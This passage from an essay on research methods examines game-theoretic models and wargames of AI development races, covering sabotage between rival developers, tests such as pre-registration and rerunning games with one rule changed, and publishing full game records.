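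The objection is right about the mechanism, but it doesn't justify advice based on the model. Anyone who uses the model to recommend a policy is also claiming that what it omits would not change the recommendation. Brewer quotes Ralph Strauch, a RAND statistician, who observed that analysts defend convenient assumptions by saying readers must interpret the results in a larger context, but seldom interpret them that way themselves.

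A modeller can check whether an omission matters by adding the missing move. In the 2013 model, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without tempting its rival to cut precautions and overtake it. Now suppose that the rival can also sabotage the leader. Sabotage works half the time, and if it works, the rival can build its own AI with complete safety and get a payoff of 1. If the leader wins with safety level s, the rival's average payoff is 0.5s, so sabotage raises it by

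0.5 × (1 − 0.5s).

At a safety level of 0.4, the rival gains 0.4 from sabotage. If it would lose more than that to retaliation, it leaves the leader alone and the original result stands. If it would lose only 0.3, the leader needs a safety level of at least 0.8 to deter sabotage. But at 0.8 the rival would rather cut its own precautions and win the race, so no safety level prevents both sabotage and cutting precautions. The attacks in Intelligence Rising are a reason to do this calculation, even if nobody knows how often real governments would attack.

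Sceptics object that games mostly reproduce their designers' beliefs, as Levine argued at RAND in 1964. Brewer cites the games that Japan's Total War Research Institute ran before Pearl Harbor as an example of how gaming could bolster the preferences of a person or an institution. He also suspected that the military built many of its models and games after making the decisions they were supposed to inform. Goldblum and Reddie warn that umpires could steer a game towards a result that justifies a sponsor's programme. An organisation that campaigns against AI races and an AI company worried about regulation could both be tempted to do this.

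This objection is strongest when a game turns out as its designers expected, and much weaker when players resist the design, as they did in DETEX, the Pentagon game built to encourage nuclear use. A modeller should give more weight to results that go against the design, but only after checking the rules for faults, such as the one in the AI race experiment that spared losers any setback.

### Tests a modeller could run

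Researchers should write down their prediction before play, including who will do what and which result would count against the model. Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, so readers can see that these failed. They then built a model in which players follow one of four simple strategies, and strategies that earn more become more common. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that the model's main settings imply people will choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum risk of a setback is 60%, and 2% of the time when it is 90%. Real players behaved almost identically at both levels.

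The model fits better if its players respond much less to payoffs and switch strategies at random more often. But Fernández Domingos and Han chose these settings to fit the results, so the better fit doesn't test the model. To test it, they could use the same settings to predict what people will do at a maximum risk of, say, 75%, publish the prediction, and then recruit new players.

**A modeller can test an explanation by rerunning the game with one rule changed.** Suppose a modeller thinks governments in a game sabotage their rivals only because nobody can identify the attacker. The organisers could randomly assign teams to ten games with anonymous sabotage and ten in which the victim always learns who did it. If sabotage happened in five of the anonymous games and none of the others, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. With four games of each kind,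 a difference of two games to none would arise by chance 43% of the time. Detecting a small effect would take hundreds of games, but twenty may be enough to detect a large one.

The organisers could check Control's influence more easily by giving the players' written moves to a second group of umpires who have not seen the original rulings. If the second group rules differently at the turning point, the ending depended on who the umpires were.

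**Designers should publish the full record of a game**, including the rules, the scenario, every move and ruling, and the players' reasons. Goldblum and Reddie published SIGNAL's manual and an account of their design decisions so that others could repeat or alter the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* used public data from the AI race experiment to compare language models with people. To protect privacy, those data leave out what players wrote in the survey afterwards, which might have shown why players who were behind chose Unsafe.

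A full record also lets researchers compare a game with later events, which Brewer thought they should do routinely. If the same assumption about an opponent kept producing wrong results, they would know to re-examine it. In the Paris session of Intelligence Rising, the crisis over chips began in the game's 2026, so anyone with the record could start comparing the two now.
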